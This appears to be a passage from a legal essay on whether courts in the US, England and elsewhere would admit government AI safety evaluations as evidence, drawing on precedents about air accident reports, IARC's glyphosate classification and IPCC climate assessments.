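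An investigator's lack of skill can be enough to exclude a report. In *Fraley v. Rockwell*, an Ohio case that the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Beech*, the trial judge rejected another Navy crash report because the investigator who wrote it was inexperienced and the field was highly complex.

The record also has to be the office's own, not just a staff member's. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, the claimants' expert had done the research behind a petition to the federal vehicle-safety agency. The agency rejected the petition, but some of its staff had written memoranda supporting the expert's methods. The trial judge excluded the memoranda as hearsay. An email in which a CAISI researcher criticised a model would face the same objection, particularly if CAISI had published a different conclusion.

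### The AI bodies under Rule 803(8)

No court appears to have applied Rule 803(8) to the AI work of CAISI or AISI, or to the International AI Safety Report, so the analysis below is based on the rule and on *Beech*.

CAISI has the strongest case for getting its reports admitted. It is part of a federal agency whose statutory work is measurement and testing. The requirement that an investigation be "legally authorized" does not seem demanding, because in *Beech* Morgan investigated the crash on his squadron commander's orders, under a Navy legal manual. CAISI's scores are findings, and under *Beech* so is its conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's staff are specialists who published within weeks of testing and were not preparing for a lawsuit.

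DeepSeek could reply that CAISI held no hearing and kept some of the test questions secret. It might add that CAISI, as part of the US Commerce Department, had a commercial motive to rate a Chinese model low. I expect most judges would treat these as arguments about how much weight the report deserves.

 

An evaluation published by AISI alone would raise the question of whether the exception covers foreign public offices. AISI is part of a government department, and the rule's text does not limit it to American offices. A federal court has treated a Chinese ministry as a public office, though it doubted that the exception covered papers the ministry had written for the lawsuit. AISI does not write its evaluations for lawsuits, so that doubt would not apply to them. The question of foreign offices hardly arises for the Kimi K3 assessment, because CAISI, the American office, published it jointly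 with AISI.

The institutes' guidance fits the exception less well than their test results do. NIST's draft on misuse contains recommendations, and *Beech* limits the exception to statements based on a factual investigation. The draft is also still out for comment, so a defendant could argue that it is not yet NIST's settled view.

The International AI Safety Report would probably not qualify as a public record. A claimant could point to its official commission and AISI's role in the secretariat, but the writers' discretion over the text and the report's disclaimers make it hard to call it a statement "of a public office". The report also summarises other people's studies, which may not count as an investigation.

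The UN AI panel's report has a similar weakness. The UN has not adopted the panel's conclusions as its own, so even a judge who accepted the UN as a public office might not accept the report as the UN's statement. American prosecutors have used UN records before. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Honore M'Biye* (1981), the trial judge had admitted a UN official's affidavit that a search of personnel files found no sign that the defendant had ever worked at the UN. The government defended that ruling under Rule 803(10), a companion rule on searches that find no record. Unlike the panel, that official was describing his own office's files.

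### Experts, treatises and judicial notice

A report that does not qualify under Rule 803(8) can still reach the jury through an expert witness. Under Rule 703, an expert may base her opinion on inadmissible material if experts in her field would reasonably rely on such material. An AI safety researcher could surely say that she had consulted the International AI Safety Report. But the side that called her may not show the jury the inadmissible passages unless their value in helping jurors assess her opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. This limit is meant to stop a party from using an expert to put inadmissible hearsay before the jury.

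Rule 803(18), the exception for learned treatises, is more useful to someone who wants jurors to hear the words themselves. It covers statements in a "treatise, periodical, or pamphlet" that an expert relies on in her testimony or that a lawyer puts to an expert in cross-examination. The publication must first be shown to be a reliable authority. If the opposing expert does not accept that it is, the claimant's own expert can testify to its reliability, or the judge can take judicial notice of it. The lawyer may then read the passage aloud, and jurors may treat it as proof of what it states, but they do not get a copy to take into the jury room.

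The learned treatise exception to the hearsay rule looks like the best way to get the International AI Safety Report into evidence in American courts, because its authors need not be officials or have run any tests. The report's disclaimers would not necessarily prevent the claimant from using it, since a publication can be a reliable authority even if some contributors don't endorse every sentence. But the other side could use the disclaimers in cross-examination.

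Under Rule 201, a judge can also take judicial notice of a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, either because it is common knowledge locally or because a source whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned confirms it. In a civil case, the jury must then accept the fact as conclusive. A judge could properly notice that Bengio and colleagues published the second edition of their report in February 2026 and that it contained a particular warning. But a judge should not take judicial notice that the warning was correct if qualified experts dispute it.

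### Reports that Congress keeps out of court

Congress has made some official reports inadmissible, however reliable they are. One such rule covers NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which may investigate why buildings and other structures used by the public have failed. Under the U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2024), "no part" of a report from such an investigation may be evidence in a damages suit about anything the report mentions.

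This provision does not cover a CAISI evaluation, though an AI developer might try to use it against one. It applies only to investigations of structural failures and investigations under the National Construction Safety Team Act. Congress added the construction team investigations in 2002, which suggests that a new kind of NIST investigation is not covered until Congress adds it.

In practice, a similar statute keeps only some of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages suits. TKK Law's *Crash Reports* distinguishes the factual reports that investigators prepare from the reports in which the Board itself determines the probable cause. The Board does not object to courts admitting the factual reports, according to a passage that Alan Armstrong Law quotes. So a widow suing an airline could use the investigators' description of the wreckage, but not the Board's opinion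 about why the plane crashed. Under *Beech* she could have used both. The statute covers transport accidents, so it does not apply to CAISI's work either.

The usual justification for these bars is that investigators should concentrate on preventing accidents, not on serving as witnesses for one side in lawsuits. Congress also did not want a government finding on the cause to replace the jury's. Some of this reasoning applies to AI testing, because government testers depend heavily on what developers choose to share, and a company might share less if it expected the results to be used in court. Congress could consider a similar bar for that reason, but judges cannot create one themselves.

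### Getting the testers to testify

A party that cannot get an evaluation admitted might try to call the people who carried it out. Commerce Department regulations (15 CFR Part 15) make this difficult by requiring employees to get approval from the department's lawyers before they testify about their official work or produce official documents. The department's stated aims include staying impartial between private litigants and keeping public money for public purposes. In *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court refused to punish an FBI agent who had followed the Attorney General's orders to withhold files, and many federal agencies now have similar rules.

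Because of the restriction, a claimant cannot count on a CAISI tester to explain the results, and a developer cannot count on cross-examining one. If the judge admits the evaluation anyway, the developer's main response will be to call its own expert to criticise the method.

### England: from hearsay to opinion

Under section 1 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts cannot exclude evidence because it is hearsay. Section 4 leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give it. The judge may consider, among other things, whether the party relying on the evidence could reasonably have called the original author as a witness, whether the author wrote at the time of the events, and whether the statement passed through several people. A report by an AISI on its own tests would do fairly well on these factors. The International AI Safety Report would do worse on the last one, because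 it often describes what other researchers wrote about their experiments.

The more serious English objection is that a report contains someone else's opinion. In *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), magistrates had convicted a driver of careless driving after a collision. The owner of the other car sued, but his son, who had been driving it, died before the trial, leaving him without a witness. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the conviction as evidence of negligence, and the owner lost. Parliament changed the law on criminal convictions in 1968, but under the broader rule, one decision-maker's findings of fact are still generally not evidence of those facts in a later case.

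The court originally reasoned that the conviction was irrelevant, as though a driver whom magistrates had found careless was no more likely than anyone else to have been careless. In the High Court's *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt called that idea "absurd" if taken literally and gave a better justification. He said a fair trial requires the judge to assess the evidence personally rather than adopt somebody else's assessment.

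*Rogers* arose from a pleasure flight in May 2011, when a Tiger Moth plane crashed in Dorset and killed the passenger, Orlando Rogers. His family claimed that the pilot, Scott Hoyle, had tried to loop the plane too low and without enough training. Hoyle said that the rudder pedals had jammed. The Air Accident Investigation Branch, part of the Department for Transport, had examined the wreckage, interviewed witnesses and analysed GPS data. The family wanted to use the Branch's report as evidence, but Hoyle objected that it was inadmissible opinion.

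Leggatt admitted the whole report, writing that it would be "foolish and blinkered to ignore such a valuable resource". A judge may use only the evidence that the parties present, but an accident inspector also uses technical knowledge and experience of other crashes. The inspectors' opinions therefore added something that an earlier judge's findings would not. Where the inspectors had drawn an inference that needed no expertise, the trial judge could draw her own.

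In *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. Sheehan (2014), in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence*, noted that the detailed court rules on expert witnesses did not apply because nobody had commissioned the report for the lawsuit. Sheehan also noted that although opinions that needed no expertise were strictly inadmissible, the trial judge should normally read the whole report and ignore them, which saves the parties from arguing over every sentence.

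Judges can still exclude such a report at their discretion. HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision* (2014) recounts that the Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association asked the court to do so, arguing that admitting the report would harm future investigations. The court declined. Leggatt had already answered a similar argument by reasoning that a published report that leaves witnesses anonymous does not expose them to more litigation, and that excluding it would give lawyers more reason to track them down.

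That answer is less convincing for AI. AISI cannot make a developer anonymous in a report about the developer's own model, and a claimant may later sue the company that granted access. Air accident inspectors can also compel people to answer questions, although they rarely need to. An AI company would have a better argument for exclusion than the airlines did, particularly if it had given AISI confidential access that no law required.

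The UK Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Evans v Barclays Bank Plc and others* has made the boundaries less certain. The case concerned claims against banks over cartels that traders had run in online chatrooms. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to rely on a European Commission decision against another bank about a different cartel. It also held that *Hollington* is not limited to judges' findings, which removes one of the reasons Leggatt had given for admitting the air accident report.

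His other reason, the inspectors' expertise, seems to survive. The UK Supreme Court relied on *Rogers* repeatedly and kept the exception for expert evidence. But it added that even experts' opinions are inadmissible on the issues the court has to decide. Read literally, that would exclude an inspector's opinion on the cause of a crash whenever the cause was in dispute, though *Rogers* allowed such opinions. The court probably did not mean to go that far without saying so, especially as a 1972 statute lets expert witnesses give opinions on the issues in a case.

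The effect may be greater for public inquiries. In *The admissibility of disclosure, evidence and reports arising from public inquiries*, Green, Sheridan and Leenane (2026) argue that an inquiry's conclusions are now generally inadmissible in later proceedings. They acknowledge a conflicting High Court decision from 2005, *Mairs*, which the Supreme Court did not discuss. If they are right, the findings of a judge who chaired an inquiry into an AI disaster would be harder to use at trial than a technical report by AISI. The inquiry report could still help a claimant before trial, if the defendant asks the court to throw out the claim and she needs to show what evidence she is likely to have by the trial.

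AISI's test results should be admissible in England under *Rogers*. Kimi K3's one completion of the simulated attack in ten attempts is a fact the testers recorded, and their view of which real networks it could break into is expert opinion. The International AI Safety Report would also be easier to admit in England than in the United States, because an English judge would ask whether its writers were experts and would not need to decide whether they were a public office. A statement in either document that a particular developer had been careless would be much more open to challenge, because the judge has to decide that question.

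## Cancer classifications: how courts have used IARC

After a court admits an official report, someone must still decide what it proves. Judges have faced this problem repeatedly in lawsuits over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Thousands of people with cancer have since sued Monsanto, Roundup's maker. IARC's phrase means something much narrower than that Roundup probably caused a claimant's illness, though a juror might easily read it that way.

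### What "probably carcinogenic" means

Since 1971 IARC has brought together working groups of scientists to review research on possible causes of cancer. The groups read existing studies rather than run experiments, and publish their conclusions in volumes called Monographs. A Monograph is therefore a synthesis report, like the International AI Safety Report. Unlike the AI report, it ends by classifying each suspected cause according to how strong the evidence is that it causes cancer.

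A working group grades the evidence from people and the evidence from laboratory animals, and also looks at how the substance acts on cells. The grades then largely determine the classification. These were the usual routes when IARC considered glyphosate:

| Group | Label | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient in humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited in humans, sufficient in animals |
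| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited in humans, less than sufficient in animals (or inadequate in humans, sufficient in animals) |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too weak for the other groups |

For glyphosate, the working group found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and limited evidence that it does in humans. "Limited" means that exposed people get cancer more often and the substance is a credible explanation, but scientists cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or confounding, where something else explains the pattern. For example, farmers who spray glyphosate often spray other pesticides too, and one of those might be causing the cancers.

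Those two grades automatically put glyphosate in Group 2A. The classification did not require an estimate of the chance that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, and IARC states that the word "probably" in the group's label has "no quantitative significance".

IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how dangerous the substance is. IARC defines a hazard as something that can cause cancer under some circumstances, and a risk as the amount of cancer to expect from a given exposure. It identifies hazards and leaves other bodies to assess risks. A Group 1 substance might cause far fewer cancers than one in Group 2A because few people are exposed to it. IARC lists a hazard even when the risk at present exposures is very low, since a new use could expose people to far more of it. This is sensible for an early-warning system, but a claimant has to prove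 that the substance caused harm at the exposure she actually had.

### The 2018 Roundup ruling

Judge Vince Chhabria oversaw the Roundup cases in the American federal courts and split them into two stages. The first addressed whether glyphosate can cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, at doses people might realistically receive (general causation). The second addressed whether Roundup caused a particular claimant's lymphoma (specific causation).

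The claimants relied heavily on IARC. In 2018, after seven days of hearings, Chhabria ruled that the classification was not enough to get them through the first stage, because IARC's inquiry was "different in kind" from a civil trial. IARC had asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer under some circumstances. The court had to ask whether it could do so at the highest dose a person might plausibly get, and Chhabria suggested picturing a gardener who sprays Roundup for hours, several times a week, for decades, without protective equipment. IARC had also classified glyphosate for cancer in general, while the lawsuits were about one kind. Finally, IARC's "probably" did not mean "more likely than not", which is what a claimant must prove.

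Christopher Portier, a biostatistician and one of the claimants' own experts, had drawn the same distinction. He had written to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) urging it to declare glyphosate a probable carcinogen and then work out whether people were exposed to enough of it to cause concern.

Chhabria held that experts who merely "parrot" IARC's analysis were not enough, and he warned that he might not let them testify before a jury at all. Although he would not rely on IARC's overall conclusion, he did rely on its narrower finding that glyphosate causes cancer in laboratory animals. In his view, that finding made it more plausible that glyphosate causes cancer in people, and it suggested that an expert who read the animal studies the same way was within the scientific mainstream.

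The claimants' case could proceed because three of their six experts, including Portier, had gone beyond IARC's classification and analysed the human studies themselves. Chhabria thought those studies rather weak evidence. Several that compared lymphoma patients with people without the disease suggested a modest link. The Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 57,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, found none, though about 37% of them had not answered a follow-up survey and the researchers had to estimate their exposure with a model. An expert could reasonably trust either kind of study more, so Chhabria left the choice to a jury.

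### What the *Hardeman* jury heard

Edwin Hardeman used Roundup from the 1980s until 2012 and was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma in early 2015. His was the first federal Roundup case to go to trial. Monsanto asked that the jury decide causation before hearing evidence that the company had tried to influence regulators. Judge Chhabria agreed, but splitting the trial this way was unfair to Hardeman, because jurors would wonder how glyphosate could be dangerous if governments had allowed it for decades. To correct this, he let them hear about IARC's classification, though not the details behind it. He also let them hear that the EPA and two European agencies still approved glyphosate. He excluded similar conclusions from other countries and told the jury not to defer to any of these bodies.

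The jury awarded Hardeman about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages. Chhabria cut the punitive damages to $20 million. Monsanto appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost. According to the court's opinion in *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021), the company objected to the classification under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. Monsanto argued that the classification proved very little because IARC had collected no new data and had not measured real-world risk. The appeal judges replied that this missed the point, because Chhabria had admitted the classification to offset the effect of splitting the trial. Evidence from more regulators would have repeated what the first three said and encouraged jurors to weigh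 agencies against each other instead of studying the science.

*Hardeman* is therefore a weak precedent for using a classification as proof. The jury heard IARC's classification as background, which the trial's unusual structure made necessary. The appeal judges also thought the jury would probably have reached the same verdict on causation without it.

IARC's classification came too late to support Hardeman's claim that Monsanto should have warned him. He had to prove that the danger was known or knowable by 2012, when he stopped using Roundup, and IARC did not classify glyphosate until 2015. He relied instead on older material, including a 1985 EPA classification of glyphosate as a possible carcinogen (which the agency later reversed) and several studies from the 1990s. Dr Parry, a scientist Monsanto had hired, had also urged the company in the late 1990s to run tests that it never fully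 carried out. The Ninth Circuit held that this evidence was enough. It also held that the EPA's approval of the label did not block the claim, an issue that returned in *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

### The arithmetic of "more likely than not"

Monsanto also argued that the measured increases in risk were too small. It said that Hardeman's experts could not point to a properly adjusted study in which glyphosate more than doubled the odds of lymphoma. Doubling matters because if exposure more than doubles the risk, roughly speaking, more than half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to it, so it is more likely than not to have caused any given case.

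Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people get a disease without being exposed to a chemical, and 14 in every 1,000 get it with exposure. The relative risk (RR) is 14/10, or 1.4. Of the 14 exposed people who fall ill, about 10 would have fallen ill anyway and 4 did so because of the chemical. The share due to the chemical is 4/14, or 29%. In general,

share of exposed cases due to exposure = (RR − 1) / RR.

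If the relative risk is 2.0 and 20 exposed people fall ill, 10 of them would have fallen ill anyway, so exactly 50% of the cases are attributable to the exposure. "More likely than not" means more than 50%, so a claimant relying only on statistics needs a relative risk above 2.0.

Most of the glyphosate studies reported odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. The last column below applies the formula to some of the figures Chhabria considered, assuming that glyphosate caused the excess.

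| Study | Estimate (95% interval) | Share due to glyphosate |
|---|---|---|
| Three American studies pooled, standard model | 2.1 (1.1 to 4.0) | 52% |
| The same three, more cautious model | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.8) | 38% |
| Swedish study, adjusted for other pesticides | 1.51 (0.77 to 2.94) | 34% |
| IARC's combination of several studies | 1.3 (1.03 to 1.65) | 23% |
| Canadian study, not adjusted for other pesticides | 1.2 (0.83 to 1.74) | 17% |

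Monsanto was nearly right. One adjusted figure exceeded 2.0, but the same researchers got 1.6 when they analysed the same data more cautiously.

Even at 1.65, the top of the interval around IARC's own figure, glyphosate would account for only 39% of the lymphomas among people who used it. Someone could accept everything IARC found and still conclude that most of those patients got the disease from something else. The figure itself might still establish general causation, because a chemical that causes a quarter of the cases among its users can cause the disease. But no one can tell from the formula which patients make up that quarter.

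Courts disagree on how to handle this. In 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back, the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk, though it accepted that other evidence about a particular claimant could make up for a lower figure. In *Hardeman*, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a relative risk of 2.0 for expert testimony, saying that it had never insisted on a fixed number and that judges needed flexibility.

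Courts have good reasons not to insist on a doubled risk. A relative risk is an average, and the claimant may not be an average user. In the Canadian study, people who used glyphosate for two days a year or less had no increase in their odds of lymphoma, while those who used it more, as Hardeman did, had about twice the usual odds. But those figures were not adjusted for other pesticides, so Chhabria did not let the experts say that Hardeman's risk had doubled. He let them say only that the disease seemed to become more common as exposure rose.

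The formula can also undercount the people a chemical has harmed. If a chemical brings on a cancer at 50 that the patient would otherwise have developed at 70, it has harmed him badly without adding to the number of people who ever get the disease. And if the study was confounded, a relative risk above 2.0 may not mean that the chemical probably caused the cancer.

Hardeman's experts tried to get from the average to his own case by differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an illness and eliminates them until the most likely one remains. Hepatitis C can cause this lymphoma, and Hardeman had carried the virus for decades, but the experts ruled it out because nothing showed that it had been active in the ten years before his diagnosis. Unknown causes were harder to rule out, since they account for 70% or more of cases and no test can exclude them. The experts had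 to argue that the link with glyphosate was strong enough to make it a substantial cause, which depended on the same modest numbers. The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument on the evidence as a whole, but it is the least convincing part of the opinion.

Claimants still need such an expert. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Bulone v. Monsanto Company*, the district court excluded Angelo Bulone's only expert on general causation, which entitled Monsanto to judgment without a trial despite IARC's classification.

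### An Australian judge decides for himself

Kelvin McNickle sprayed Roundup from a knapsack almost every working day for his father's vegetation business. He developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma in 2018 and led a class action against Monsanto. In the Federal Court of Australia's *McNickle v Huntsman Chemical Company Australia Pty Ltd (Initial Trial)* (2024), Justice Lee, sitting without a jury, considered much of the same science as Chhabria had and found general causation unproved.

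Lee handled the expert evidence with unusual care. He wanted to send the scientific questions to independent referees, but both sides objected, so he appointed a medical professor, Sir John Savill, as an assessor. Savill could explain the evidence to him and ask the experts to clarify their answers, but had no say in the decision. The experts met in ten "conclaves", facilitated by an independent barrister, and wrote joint reports on where they agreed and disagreed. Different conclaves covered human studies, animal studies, cell studies and exposure.

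The parties agreed to admit any report from a regulator or scientific body that the experts had relied on, including IARC's, and to argue only about its weight. Lee described IARC's grading scheme in some detail and borrowed from it. He noted, for example, that when the human and animal evidence is too weak, evidence about cells can support only a finding of "possibly carcinogenic". But he thought it simplistic to assume that a scientist's "probable" carries over to the legal question. His concluding analysis weighs the studies and does not mention IARC's classification.

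Lee found the studies less persuasive than IARC had. He considered the Agricultural Health Study the best evidence available, and it had found no link. Most of the studies that did suggest a link included few glyphosate users and had not corrected for other pesticides. IARC had found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, but Lee was not satisfied on the evidence before him that glyphosate causes cancer even in rats and mice. He accepted that glyphosate can damage genetic material in laboratory dishes, but he did not accept that anyone had shown how this would lead to lymphoma in people.

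A connection with IARC made one witness less persuasive. Professor Smith, who testified for McNickle, had sat on IARC's scientific advisory board and served on its working groups. He said he had become an expert witness partly because attacks on IARC annoyed him. Lee did not find that Smith had acted as IARC's advocate, but regarded him as someone who had "committed himself to one side of a controversy" and therefore examined his evidence more closely. Lee treated partisanship as affecting the weight of expert evidence rather than its admissibility. In an earlier Federal Court of Australia ruling, *McNickle v Huntsman Chemical Company Australia Pty Ltd (Evidentiary Ruling)* (2023), he had refused to exclude an expert whom Monsanto accused of lacking independence.

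Monsanto wanted Lee to answer "no" to the question of whether Roundup can cause lymphoma. He declined, because the science was "not all one way" and later research might strengthen the link. His order states only that McNickle had not proved it. This can be reconciled with the American rulings because the judges had different questions to decide. Lee had to decide whether the evidence persuaded him, while Chhabria had to decide whether a jury could reasonably listen to the claimants' experts, and he let them testify despite his own doubts.

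No appeal court reviewed his decision, because the parties settled while there was still time to appeal. Lee approved the settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *McNickle v Huntsman Chemical Company Australia Pty Ltd (Settlement Approval)* (2024). The 1,308 registered group members received nothing, and Monsanto gave up its claim for legal costs. Lee thought the members had negligible prospects of ever obtaining compensation.

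### When a classification forces a company to speak

IARC's classification of glyphosate had a direct legal effect in California. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that the state lists as known to cause cancer, and the state listed glyphosate because of IARC's decision, according to *Circuit Court Affirms Barring Proposition 65 Warning for Glyphosate*. Farming groups and businesses sued, arguing that the warning violated the First Amendment by making them say something they believed to be false.

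In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the plaintiffs in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, as Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023) reports. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the central holding that California could not make sellers warn of a risk that no regulator had confirmed, or of a hazard that only a small part of the scientific community recognised. The majority called the warning a "controversial, fiercely contested message", as quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). It also noted that the state had less burdensome ways to spread that message.

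The environmental group NRDC (2021) had filed a brief in IARC's defence. It argued that IARC was no outlier, because the EPA's findings did not conflict with IARC's. That is hard to reconcile with the EPA's conclusion that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", which seems to address the same question as IARC's classification. NRDC's better argument was that companies would have a reason to manufacture controversy if they could avoid a warning by showing that the science is controversial.

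The same appeals court had allowed a jury to hear the classification two years earlier. But Chhabria had told those jurors to make up their own minds, and they were free to reject it. Proposition 65 would have required a company to put the warning on its product whatever it thought of the evidence.

### The case against IARC

Schachtman (2026) accuses IARC of "semantic confusion", objecting that its "probably" is not a probability and that a hazard is not a risk. His monograph was published by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against the California warning. IARC agrees on both points in its Monographs. The complaint is better aimed at lawyers and legislators who treat the label as a statement of probability or risk.

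The charge of selective reading is harder to answer. Critics point out that the chair of the glyphosate working group knew of newer, unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link, and that the group did not consider them. IARC replies that its groups use only publicly available research so that outsiders can check what they relied on. The rule stops a company from swaying a review with data that nobody else can see, but in this case it excluded the latest results from the largest study. Courts do not have to follow IARC's cut-off date. The researchers published those results a few months before Chhabria's hearings, and both he and Lee considered them.

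Critics also object that people who took part in IARC's glyphosate meeting later worked for claimants. Charles Jameson, a member of the working group, and Portier, who attended as an invited specialist, were among the six experts the Roundup claimants retained. Under IARC's rules, an invited specialist does not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the classification. IARC's *The role of epidemiology in cancer hazard identification* also has a section on minimising conflicts of interest. Later work for claimants cannot show that anyone was biased during the meeting, but opposing counsel can raise it in cross-examination.

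In *McNickle*, Monsanto's lawyers asked Smith about a letter he had signed. The letter opposed making IARC's funding depend on reforms such as publishing drafts online and summarising the studies that did not support a conclusion. Both practices would make a classification easier to defend in court, whether or not funding should depend on them.

### Dangerous capabilities as hazards

When AISI and CAISI report that a model can carry out a cyberattack, as they did with Kimi K3, their conclusion is close to a hazard finding. The expected real-world harm depends on how many attackers use the model, how good their targets' defences are and what the attackers could have done without it. The institutes also report a success rate, which IARC's label lacks, but only for attacks on a simulated network.

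Toxicologists give rodents far larger doses than people receive, because a small effect would be hard to detect. Testing an AI model with its safeguards switched off serves a similar purpose. A judge who followed Chhabria's reasoning would want to know whether the model could have done the damage in the form people actually used. A claimant would find this harder to show for a model that runs behind its developer's filters than for one with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

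The claimant would also need an expert who had done more than repeat the institute's conclusions, and the arithmetic could hurt her case as much as it hurt Hardeman's. If 10 in 100 amateur hackers can break into a certain kind of network using a search engine, and 14 in 100 can do it using the model, the relative risk is 1.4, and the model accounts for only 29% of the successful break-ins by people who use it. AISI's own comparisons of this kind could supply real figures.

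A hazard finding is more useful for showing what a developer knew, if it comes early enough. IARC's classification came too late for Hardeman. The Kimi K3 results came out before the planned release of the weights, so a person later harmed by an attacker using those weights could argue that the danger was already public knowledge when they were released.

Legislators might go further and make companies print a warning whenever an institute finds a dangerous capability. American developers could then cite *Wheat Growers* to challenge the requirement, and their chances would probably depend on whether other official bodies had reached the same finding.

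## Climate assessments: how courts have used the IPCC

International tribunals and national courts have accepted the main conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, almost without argument. Governments that defend climate lawsuits belong to the IPCC and approve those conclusions, so they cannot point to regulators that disagree, as Monsanto could in response to IARC's classification of glyphosate. Judges have found it much harder to say what the conclusions require of one country, and harder still to say what they require of one company.

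### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC was founded in 1988 and has 195 member countries. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years its authors assess thousands of papers, in three working groups that cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a revised one. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

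The IPCC has to state how sure it is of its findings, in terms with fixed meanings. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When the IPCC can estimate a probability, it uses terms such as "likely", which means at least 66%, and "very likely", which means at least 90%. A court can use these much more easily than IARC's "probably", which has no numerical meaning. When the IPCC concluded that human influence was "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, it put the probability at 90% or more, well above the 50% that a civil claimant has to exceed. The confidence terms have no such numerical meaning, so a lawyer has no basis for converting "high confidence" into a probability.

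Each report has a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates must agree on its wording line by line, and the scientists present can reject changes that their chapters do not support. The chapters run to thousands of pages, and governments accept them as a whole rather than line by line.

A state that disputed a sentence in the IPCC summary in court would have to explain why its own delegates had agreed to it. Approving a scientific summary is not a legal promise, so the state could try, but it would look opportunistic. Claimants can also argue that a text every government accepted, including those of the big oil exporters, is unlikely to be exaggerated.

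*Science in the courtroom* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) examines 17 prominent climate lawsuits. The parties rarely questioned the IPCC's authority and argued instead about what its findings meant for the legal question. Judges in the Netherlands, France and Germany often stress that governments agreed to the reports, while American courts give more weight to peer review and the authors' expertise. Only the American reason works well against a company, because companies were not party to the governments' agreement. American acceptance may be less secure now that the science manual for US judges no longer has a climate chapter and the federal government has repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

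The IPCC publishes its reports years apart, so a claimant who needs a recent finding has to use sources that courts trust less.

### The two international courts

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. An advisory opinion has no defendant and does not bind states, but many large emitters took part. The court received 91 written statements and heard 107 oral ones (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025, *ICJ*). The states broadly agreed that climate change was a threat, but disagreed about their legal duties and what should happen to a state that broke them.

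Six days before the hearings opened, the ICJ's judges met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists. The court said it wanted to understand the IPCC's findings better, but it did not publish the questions or the answers. In an English or American trial, a meeting like this would probably be a ground of appeal, because the parties could not hear or challenge what the experts told the judge. It seems to have caused no trouble at the ICJ, presumably because nobody was disputing the science.

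In the opinion, the court wrote that it would "rely primarily on the IPCC reports, which participants agree constitute the best available science". The phrase "the best available science" records the participants' view, though Dunne and colleagues present it as the court's own. The opinion is therefore strong evidence that states accept the IPCC, but it gives much less guidance to a judge deciding a case in which one side rejects an official report.

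The ICJ took its account of the causes and effects of climate change from the IPCC, along with some of its definitions and some of the wording of states' duties. The IPCC had predicted that "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions would noticeably slow global warming within about two decades. The court made such cuts part of the legal standard by listing rules designed to achieve them among the measures that a diligent state should take. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) points out that the phrase also appears in the other two international opinions on climate change.

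The court did not go into how states should meet the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Foster notes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) that it did not examine, for example, whether the temperature may temporarily exceed 1.5°C, or how far states may rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air. It also left causation to later cases. The court said the link between one state's wrongdoing and a particular harm is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but not impossible to prove.

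The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had relied on the IPCC in a similar way in May 2024, when it advised a group of small island states on how a 1982 treaty on the oceans applied to climate change. The treaty requires states to take "all necessary measures" against marine pollution. The tribunal used the IPCC's definitions in deciding that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution. It then relied on the IPCC's findings of serious and irreversible harm to hold states to a "stringent" standard of diligence. *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law* (Rioseco, 2025) reports that no participant challenged the IPCC's authority. The tribunal nevertheless described the IPCC's procedures in detail, including the governments' review and the confidence scale.

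### Two governments that lost

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 the Hague District Court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The 25% figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report, which indicated that developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% to keep warming to about 2°C. The government accepted the science but denied that it had a legal duty to meet the 25% target. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

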